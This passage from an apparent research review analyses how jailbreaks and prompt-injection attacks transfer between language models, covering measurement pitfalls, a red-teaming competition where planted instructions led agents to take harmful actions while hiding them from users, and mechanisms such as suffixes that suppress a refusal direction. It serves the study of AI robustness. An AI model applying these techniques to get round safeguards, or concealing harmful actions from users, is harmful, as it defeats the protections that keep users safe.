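The researchers then repeated the experiment with a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. Again, no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the control. But the guard model let through 19% of the second attack's attempts, compared with 3% of the first's. This happened even though the second attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, while the first had tried 720.

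They chose Vicuna as their main model because safeguards have to fail sometimes for a study to measure whether they fail together. They write that diversity statistics are "undefined, not small" when failure rates approach zero. In practice, phi becomes useless before it becomes undefined. On Llama-2, the guard model let through about 1% of attempts, and pairwise comparisons of its three runs gave phi values of −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

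### One response or many

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an input works on 10% of a target's responses, a tester who takes one response has a 10% chance of recording a success. A tester who takes ten and counts any success has a 65% chance, since $1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Angell and colleagues take ten responses per input and call the average judge score an attack's strength and the highest score its success. The average describes what a single attempt achieves, while the highest score suits an attacker who can retry and will recognise a useful answer.

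A success rate based on the best of many responses can't be meaningfully compared with one based on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

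Randomness also affects what a transfer rate means. Suppose a researcher collects 100 attacks that each worked once on the source, tries each one once on the target, and 40 succeed. If all 100 would work again on the source, the attacks are 40% as effective on the target as on the source. If only 50 would work again, they are 80% as effective. In that case, rerunning them on the source would also have produced 50 failures, so most of the 60 failures on the target don't point to any difference between the models.

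When inputs are chosen because they succeeded once, some will fail when rerun, even on the source model. If 1,000 inputs each have a 5% chance of working on the source, about 50 will work the first time, and only about two or three of those 50 will work again. The problem is common in practice. Many of the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' pool failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against.

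The remedy is to choose inputs using one batch of responses and score both models on new responses. Chang and colleagues picked each model's most effective prompts using half of its responses, then measured their effect on the other half. Turning off the randomness does not make responses fully repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed had their model always pick the most likely next word, but when they sent 700 identical prompts again, 6.3% of the responses still differed.

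### Mistakes by the judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true rate at which a system fails, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparing two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of real failures and wrongly flagged 16% of safe responses on the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second.

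Automated judges can both miss failures and count failures that did not occur. In a sample of 618 responses from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the automated judges marked 402 as failures and a human annotator marked 494, although the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. Chang and colleagues' judge overcounted failures, giving an average failure rate of 52.8% that an audit reduced to 27.8%. A judge that is a safety-trained model may also refuse to give a verdict. This happened on 240 of 8,003 responses in the safeguard study, mostly where the attack had worked, and counting those refusals as safe would have lowered most of the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

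Random mistakes by the judge usually make two models' failures look less related than they are, while mistakes that the judge repeats on both models make them look more related. If two models never fail, but the judge wrongly flags the same 30 prompts out of 1,000 for each, they will appear to share 30 failures and have a phi of 1.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how much the judge affected their results. Two rounds of judging the same responses agreed at 0.926 on average, so most of the disagreement behind the control value of 0.620 came from randomness in the search. When they used the human annotator's verdicts where available, the control value became 0.594 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it.

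### Failures that happen without an attack

A model that gets a task wrong without an attack will often get it wrong under attack too, and counting that as a success overstates the attack's effect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) excluded such cases in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, which tested four models that choose actions in a web browser without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 tasks had a clean page and two altered versions, one with a comment giving a false answer and one with a comment misdescribing the data. OpenAI's Luna Decisions got 303 of the clean pages wrong. Its error rate with the false answer was 66% over all tasks and 60% over the tasks it had got right on the clean page. For the more accurate Jev 1.13, made by TypeSafe AI, excluding the tasks it had got wrong on the clean page lowered the rate only from 63% to 61%.

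They then compare two attacks on one model. Of the tasks that Jev 1.13 got right on the clean page, about 39% stayed right with the false answer, 36% with the misdescribed data, and 13% in both cases, close to the 14% expected if failures were independent. Over the whole set, whether a task survived one comment barely predicts whether it survived the other, perhaps because the false answers worked better on hard tasks and the misdescribed data on easy ones. So even a single model can fail on a substantially different set of tasks when the attack changes.

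The same filter is more awkward to apply to a pair of models because each pair gets its own test set. An input should stay only if both models handle it correctly when there is no attack, which would leave between 1,062 and 1,137 tasks for Jev 1.13 and Luna Decisions. A pair that includes a less capable model will therefore be tested on easier tasks.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent step is to remove requests that the model answers without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that models had answered without one 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Many weren't harmful, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. If two models answer that question, the table records a shared failure although nothing has gone wrong. But removing every request answered without a jailbreak also hides the dangerous ones that a badly trained model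 answers.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

When each model's record is noisy, the correlation between two records will usually be lower than the correlation between the models' true failure rates. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 allows for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}},$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two records, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the observed correlation is 0.70 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is $0.70/\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.82.

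A tester can estimate reliability from a single run by splitting the responses in half. Chang and colleagues, who had 20 responses per prompt, correlated the failure rates from the odd-numbered responses with those from the even-numbered ones. If this correlation is $h$, the reliability of all 20 responses is $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.8 implies a reliability of 0.89.

The correction assumes that the noise in one record is unrelated to the noise in the other. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both models, the observed correlation is already too high and the correction raises it further. The corrected value can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and it did for eight of Alotaibi and Ahmed's 21 pairs. For example, the filter for improbable text and the majority vote had a phi of 0.532 and reliabilities of 0.576 and 0.421, which gives a corrected value of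 1.08. Alotaibi and Ahmed take such values as a sign that the two records agree about as closely as the noise allows.

Reliability also depends on what the tester repeats. Chang and colleagues repeated only the responses to fixed prompts, while Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the entire search for prompts, which adds another source of variation. A corrected correlation of 0.82 would mean that two models tend to fail on the same prompts if only the responses were repeated, but that attackers tend to reach the same goals on both models if the search was repeated.

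## Whether weaker models share more failures

Models that break easily share more failures in total than models that seldom break, because a model with few failures has few to share. The most detailed transfer results for prompt injection suggest that easily broken models share few failures beyond what their failure rates alone would produce, and that this excess is largest among the most resistant models.

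### A competition with thirteen targets

Those results come from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 and whose attacks they pooled. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The models acted as AI agents that called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants planted instructions in places such as a customer review on a shopping site or a comment in a code file. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%.

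An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply kept the user unaware of it. A program checked the action and a judge model scored the reply. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

Every model failed at least once. Failure rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus did so in 13 of them.

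The rule about the final reply widens this gap. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and kept the user unaware in 53% of those cases. Opus kept the user unaware in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in about 2% of attempts. So Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus, but its official failure rate was 17 times as high.

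Newer models have since replaced these. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of getting through within 15 attempts against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Those rates can't be compared with the competition's, which are per attempt, and they don't show how much the newer models' failures overlap.

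### Attacks on resistant models travel further

Besides the 13 competition models, the researchers ran their pool of 2,679 attacks on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. They then grouped the attacks by source model and calculated how often each group worked on each target. These are some of the results:

| Source model | Attacks in the pool | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
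|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more fragile models |

Attacks that had broken Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, often worked on other fragile models but almost never on the two most resistant ones. Nearly every target failed more often as the source of the attacks became more resistant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped analyse the data, describes the same direction: attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". (That is slightly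 too strong, since a few attacks did carry over to more resistant models.)

The Opus row is based on only 44 attacks, and some target models faced fewer. The 44% must come from one of those models, because 19 successes out of 44 would be 43% and 20 would be 45%. It was probably one of the four models that can't read images, which skipped the computer-use attacks. For a model that failed on 20 of 44 attacks, an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 30% to 61%.

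An earlier competition on the same platform, in March and April 2025, gave similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and measured how well attacks from each source model worked on other models. Attacks that had broken resistant models transferred best, and fragile models failed on attacks from nearly every source. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about this competition, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks work across models.

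The earlier pool also drew more evenly on its sources. It included at most five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so 22 models and 44 scenarios could supply no more than 4,840, and the pool came close to that. In the later competition, seven fragile models supplied 70% of the pool.

The imbalance affects each target's failure rate over the whole pool, which would be higher if more of the attacks had come from resistant models. It doesn't distort the cells of the later matrix, because each cell uses attacks from one source. Including a target's own attacks in the pool has only a small effect on its failure rate, at least for fragile models. Qwen3 VL failed on 53% of the pool. Even if all 276 of its own attacks had worked again, it would still have failed on about 48% of the rest.

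The matrix is also harder to interpret because each attack was run only once per target. A failed transfer may be bad luck, since many reruns on the source also failed. In addition, participants reused their own and each other's ideas, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. An attack that broke Opus may therefore have already worked on easier models, which would raise the transfer rates from Opus to the others.

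### What failure rates alone would produce

Qwen3 VL failed on 53% of the pool and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier on 51%. Even if their failures were unrelated, the two models would share about 720 of them. Opus had only about 67 failures, so it can't share more than that with any model. Raw counts of shared failures will therefore be higher among fragile models, regardless of how much their weaknesses have in common.

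Even unrelated failures would transfer more often to the fragile model, as with the invented models A and C, so the asymmetry between directions isn't evidence of shared failures either.

A more useful comparison keeps the target fixed and changes the source. If failures were unrelated, a target would fail equally often on attacks from every source, apart from random variation. Sonnet 4.5 failed on at least 44% of the attacks from Opus but only 1% of those from Qwen3 VL. Opus failed on more than 10% of the attacks from Sonnet but at most 1.7% of those from all other models combined. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so it is a good check because nobody had developed attacks against it. It failed on 16% of the whole pool but at least 44% of the attacks from Opus. The target's overall failure rate can't explain these differences, because it is the same throughout each comparison.

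Pairs of fragile models show much less sign of excess shared failures. Attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on other fragile models 25% to 64% of the time. Over the whole pool, Nova 1 Premier failed on 51% of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%, and the two versions of Kimi K2 on 30% and 35%. Among attacks good enough to enter the pool, knowing that one broke Qwen3 VL therefore doesn't seem to help much in predicting whether it will break another fragile model. These success rates are very high compared with those for all attempts in the competition, most of which failed, but many of those attempts were presumably poor attacks that would have failed on any model.

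Differences in attack quality can produce this whole pattern without any two models sharing a special weakness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks are potent and the other 900 are simple. Potent attacks break each fragile model 80% of the time and each resistant model 30% of the time. Simple attacks break each fragile model 40% of the time and never break resistant ones. For a given type of attack, each model fails independently of the others.

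| | Two fragile models | One fragile, one resistant | Two resistant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of each | 440, 440 | 440, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Shared failures | 208 | 24 | 9 |
| Chance overlap | 194 | 13 | 0.9 |
| Transfer rate | 47% | 5% to the resistant model, 80% to the fragile one | 30% |
| Phi | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The fragile models share 208 failures, only 7% more than expected by chance. The resistant models share nine, which is ten times the number expected by chance. This is because only potent attacks break a resistant model, so a single success against one is strong evidence that the attack is potent. A success against a fragile model is weak evidence of that, since most of its failures come from simple attacks.

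The transfer rates in this example are close to the competition's. They are high from resistant models to fragile ones, very low in the other direction, and moderate between fragile models. The researchers suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but their matrix would look much the same if some attacks were just better written than others.

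Scenario difficulty could also explain part of the difference between the Opus and Qwen3 VL rows. Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, and those were probably easy to attack on any model. Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks must have come from at least 31 scenarios, since the pool took no more than nine from each. Comparing the two sets of attacks within the scenarios where both models failed would remove most of this problem.

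### Attacks that work almost everywhere

There is direct evidence that some attacks are much more potent than others. The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording that covered at least three scenarios, and they found five:

| Attacks in the group | Scenarios | Models broken |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 |

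The largest group of attacks worked against nine models and in about half of the 41 scenarios. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered attacks of this kind.

These counts include only a group's successes. If a group has 63 versions of an attack, a model counts as broken when just one of them works. Each of the first four groups also came from a single participant, so the number of models and scenarios where it worked depends partly on how many that person tried. Nine participants contributed to the last group, which broke nine models but worked in only three scenarios. They may have arrived at similar wording because they knew the same published techniques.

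The 2025 competition gives a cleaner measurement, because its researchers tried one attack across scenarios and changed little besides the harmful task. The attack worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, 33% on Command-R and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Fragile models may also have weaknesses of their own. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, one strategy ranked among the three most successful against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. The open-weight group was especially vulnerable to strategies that didn't rank highly overall. If fragile models had the same weaknesses as resistant ones, only more severe, the strategies should have ranked in roughly the same order for every group.

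To find weaknesses that two models share beyond an attack's general strength, researchers could run attacks found on other models several times on both, then group the attacks by scenario and by how many of the remaining models they break. If one model's failures still predicted the other's within these groups, the two would have something in common that attack strength and scenario difficulty don't explain.

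### A link between two models from one family

A small study of jailbreaks shows what such a link might look like. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, used an automated search to find jailbreaks on four open-weight models and replayed them unchanged on the other three. A jailbreak counted as working if a judge model gave the response at least 4 out of 5 for harm. The table lists the models from most to least fragile, going by their average failure rate on borrowed attacks:

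| Source | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | 70% | | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Attacks transferred well to the smallest model and poorly to the largest, but size doesn't explain the order of the models in between. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, failed on transferred attacks much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did.

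As in the competition, attacks transferred better towards fragile models. All the rates in that direction were at least 46%. In the other direction, they were at most 24%, except for the 64% from Qwen3-8B to Llama.

Comparing attacks within each column gives a different result from the competition's. Attacks from the most resistant source, GPT-OSS-120B, did worse on Qwen3-8B and Llama than attacks from any other source. If attacks differed only in potency, those from GPT-OSS-120B should have done best. They worked 72% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, compared with 16% and 8% for attacks from the two unrelated models. Attacks from GPT-OSS-20B also worked on GPT-OSS-120B 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 6% for attacks from the unrelated models.

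The two GPT-OSS models therefore seem to share weaknesses that the other two lack. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one search method and four models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attacks per cell. In that case, the 24% would be about 12 successes and the 2% would be one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that attacks transferred well between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

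### Less capable models are a separate question

The evidence so far concerns fragile models, but "weaker" can also mean less capable. The competition offers little support for a general rule that less capable models fail more often. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to fail less, but a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with either a fairly strong relationship or none.

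Models with similar capability could differ a lot in resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance, and GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more resistant.

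*HarmBench* (2024) compared 33 models and found that attack success rates varied little within a family of models but a great deal between families. It concluded that training affects these rates far more than size does. Later figures don't fully support the finding of little variation within families. In the competition, the failure rate fell with increasing capability, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Schneier on Security reports 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, but 30.4% and 43.9% for two other models in the same family. Among one company's models, the more capable ones may be more resistant, but capability may still be a poor guide to resistance across companies.

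Low capability can also make a model look resistant. In *The Trojan Example*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks on several models and tried each set on the others. Those from GPT-4o worked only 17% of the time on Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, according to a judge model that read the responses. But a second judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, found few refusals. Llama had usually tried to comply, but its answers were incoherent because it couldn't make sense of the disguised request. The answers were useless to an attacker, but the model's safety training hadn't stopped the attack.

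In the opposite direction, jailbreaks developed on Llama3-8B worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 93% of the time. That is much higher than we would expect if attacks seldom transferred from small models to large ones. Liu and colleagues found that the search had settled on simpler attacks for Llama, which more capable models could also follow.

However, jailbreaks from GPT-4.1-mini worked on Gemini 96% of the time, so the 93% for jailbreaks from Llama isn't evidence of a special link between Llama and Gemini. Gemini was vulnerable to this kind of attack in general. When Llama is the target, a transfer rate based on harmful answers depends on both whether Llama agrees to help and whether it is able to.

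### More accurate models agree more when both are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* studied ordinary mistakes and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate. This seems to contradict the idea that weaker models share more failures. The pattern held for 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and the more accurate models' deviations from human ratings were more closely correlated.

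On the set with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts this agreement from the two models' accuracy and whether they come from the same company. For two models from different companies, it predicts agreement of about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points. On the set with 349 models, accuracy had a smaller effect, and sharing a company or a basic architecture each added about seven points.

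This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it can rise while the number of shared failures falls. Suppose two accurate models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. If they agree on 74% of those 60, they give the same wrong answer to about 44. Now suppose two less accurate models each get 500 wrong, including 350 that both get wrong. If they agree on 52% of those 350, they give the same wrong answer to 182. The less accurate pair has more shared failures and more identical wrong answers, despite its lower agreement rate.

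A plausible reason for agreement to rise with accuracy is that less accurate models make many of their errors by more or less guessing, and two models that guess will often pick different options. As models improve, those errors disappear, and a larger share of the remaining errors may come from questions with a particularly tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because two models that both know the right answer will agree with each other and both be marked wrong.

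In both this study and the prompt-injection competition, the models that fail least can share only a few failures, but the failures they have are more alike than chance would predict. In the competition, failures are alike when the same inputs break both models, while in this study they are alike when the models' wrong answers match.

Some pairs of models are unusual in ways the averages don't show. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions (roughly 3,000), and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

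## Why an attack carries over to some models and not to others

Some attacks are stronger than others, which could explain most of the pattern in the prompt-injection competition. Attack strength can't explain why jailbreaks carried over so well between the two GPT-OSS models, which seem to share weaknesses. Researchers have looked for the causes of shared weaknesses in how models represent text internally, how attacks change those representations, and chance variation in training.

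### Models that represent text alike

Each layer of a language model encodes the prompt as long lists of numbers, called representations, which the next layer takes as input. Angell and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations. If so, models that represent prompts in similar ways should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues compared models by which prompts each one treats as alike. Comparing representations number by number would not be useful, because they may differ in length and each model arranges its numbers in its own way. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of their 20 open-weight models and recorded one representation per prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the Jaccard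 similarity of their neighbour lists, which is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the models share an average of 50 neighbours out of 100, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Neighbours picked at random would give about 0.005.

The transfer score measures how well a jailbreak's average judge score on the source model predicts whether it breaks the target, meaning that at least one of the target's ten responses scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The researchers calculated how often a prompt that broke the target had a higher average on the source than a prompt that didn't. The score would be 0.5 if the source's results didn't help predict the target's, and 1 if they predicted them perfectly. Each pair of models' final score is the average of the two directions, with each model serving once as the source.

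No highly similar pair of models had a low transfer score, although some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, four of which match models from the same family.

Differences in potency among the inputs are enough to explain why dissimilar pairs can have high scores. A fragile target would raise a transfer rate, but it doesn't raise this score by itself. In the earlier example, half the inputs break any model 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If the tester knew the source's failure rates exactly, the transfer score would be 0.90, even though the two models have nothing in common beyond the inputs.

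Angell and colleagues then tried to increase the similarity within three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained the source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but on none of its responses to harmful requests. They mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing such requests. The largest change was between Google's Gemma-2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, whose similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59.

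Transfer improved in all three pairs after this training. Public jailbreaks that worked well on the trained source did better on the target than those that worked well on the original source. New jailbreaks optimized on the trained source also transferred better than those optimized on the original.

This is good evidence that imitating a target's harmless answers makes a model a better source of attacks on that target, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason. The training data also included 5,120 refusals, which may have made the source more resistant. If so, only the more potent jailbreaks would still have worked well on it, and those transfer better to any model. Similarity also jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer changed in a somewhat different pattern. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. A helpful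 control would be to train the source on a third model's harmless answers, with the same refusals, and check whether transfer to the original target rises just as much.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of this study accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds that jailbreaks asking a model to play a persona transferred far more often than those that hid the request in a cipher. It attributes this to natural language drawing on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Capability could also explain part of the difference, because a model that can't decode a cipher can't give a harmful answer to it, much as Llama3-8B couldn't follow Liu and colleagues' disguised requests.

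Belonging to the same family is a poor substitute for measured similarity between models. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts optimized on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 35.5% to 49.8% of the time on four smaller Qwen2.5 models and 24.0% to 50.2% of the time on four Llama models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, but testing with only one source model can't show whether they differ from Qwen in some relevant way or are just hard to break. *JailBound* warns that its results don't establish that family similarity or shared weaknesses in refusal play a causal role.

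### What a suffix does inside a model

The similarity between two models can't explain why one jailbreak transfers between them and another doesn't. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the attacks themselves. They studied short, nonsensical-looking suffixes produced by automatic optimization. For each of four open-weight models, they ran the optimization 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and then tried the suffixes on the other requests. Most of their study therefore concerns transfer between requests on a single model.

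Their measurements depend on a refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful requests minus the average representation of harmless ones. In earlier experiments, adding this direction to a model's representations made it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model refuse harmful ones less often. Write $v$ for the refusal direction, $r$ for the representation of a request alone and $r'$ for the representation with the suffix added. The product $r\cdot v$ measures how strongly the request by itself activates refusal, and the suffix's push is

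$$r\cdot v - r'\cdot v.$$

A suffix can also shift the representation in ways unrelated to the refusal direction, and the researchers measured the size of that shift separately.

The push was the best predictor overall. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 on Llama-2-7B, with Vicuna-13B and Qwen-2.5-3B in between. Movement unrelated to refusal mattered less. With the push held constant, it raised the odds on two models and lowered them on the other two.

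Whether a suffix found on one request worked on another depended little on how similar the two requests were in meaning, such as whether both were about fraud or one was about fraud and the other about weapons. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and less than 1% when it was measured with a separate text-comparison model.

How strongly a request activates refusal had a less consistent effect. On its own, it predicted jailbreak success only for Vicuna. When the analysis also included the push, requests that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. This is partly arithmetic, because when two requests receive the same push, the one that starts further along the refusal direction also ends further along it. Success seems to depend on how much of the refusal signal remains after the suffix is added.

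This nearly restates the outcome, since a model that no longer represents a request as one to refuse will probably answer it. But different jailbreaks could have worked by quite different mechanisms, and separate evidence suggests that many work by similar ones. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, very different classes less effective on the same model.

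The suffix study tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes found on Llama worked much better on Qwen, the more fragile of the two, than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama. From Llama to Qwen, suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. In the other direction, none of the measurements predicted success, probably because so few suffixes succeeded.

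Ball and colleagues also tested their account by changing the attack. When they altered the search on Llama-3.2-1B to favour suffixes with a larger push, the share of request-suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell at two others. When they reworded requests, the change in how strongly a request activated refusal correlated negatively with the change in its success rate, as expected, but only weakly (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama). These experiments show that the push is partly a cause of success on a single model. Ball and colleagues didn't test whether changing the push alters transfer to another model.

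### Images that broke only one model

Some attacks work very well on the source model but barely work on others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found this with more than 40 open-weight models that accept both images and text. They optimized images to make a model comply with the harmful requests that accompanied them. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized on, and a single image worked for many different requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the source model's underlying language model or image-processing component.

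Attacking several models together didn't improve transfer either. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight, even for requests that the optimization hadn't used, but failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers then tested for transfer between nearly identical models. They took four models with the same components and starting parameters, and trained three of them on additional data. An image optimized on the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. Extra training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image that scored about 87.5% on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. The researchers got strong transfer only by attacking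 eight near-copies of a target at once, and even that failed on a model whose image connector had an extra stage of training.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom. There are at most about $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of the length that text attacks typically use, but around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size in their experiments. Among so many images, a search can find one that exploits the quirks of any given set of models without exploiting anything that other models share. This would explain why breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

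Text attacks may overfit the source model too, though much less severely. *JailBound* compared two sets of prompts from Qwen2.5-14B. The set from the part of the search that aimed for the highest attack scores on that model transferred less well than the other set to all eight of the Llama and Qwen targets above.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) has since reported image jailbreaks that carry over from an open-weight model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 2024 failures depended at least partly on how the researchers made the images.

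### Shared inputs and private representations

Transfer may also depend on which part of a model an attack acts on. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input data, which all models receive in the same form, can transfer. They argue that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

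Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and combines its numbers using fixed weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Suppose one model stores $\phi(x)$ and uses the weights $w$, so its output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, and uses the weights $Q^{T}w$. The two changes cancel, so its output is also $w\cdot\phi(x)$. An attacker who changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

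Suppose the attacker instead adds $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which can differ greatly. For example, suppose the first network stores (2, 5) and outputs the first number, while the second stores (5, 2) and outputs the last, so both output 2. Subtracting 4 from the first number in each network changes the first network's output to −2, but the second still outputs 2 because it doesn't use the number that changed.

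Gupta and colleagues also calculate that when $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, and is as likely to push the output in the opposite direction as in the intended one. Ignoring direction, the typical effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first, where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 3,000 dimensions, that is about 1.5%.

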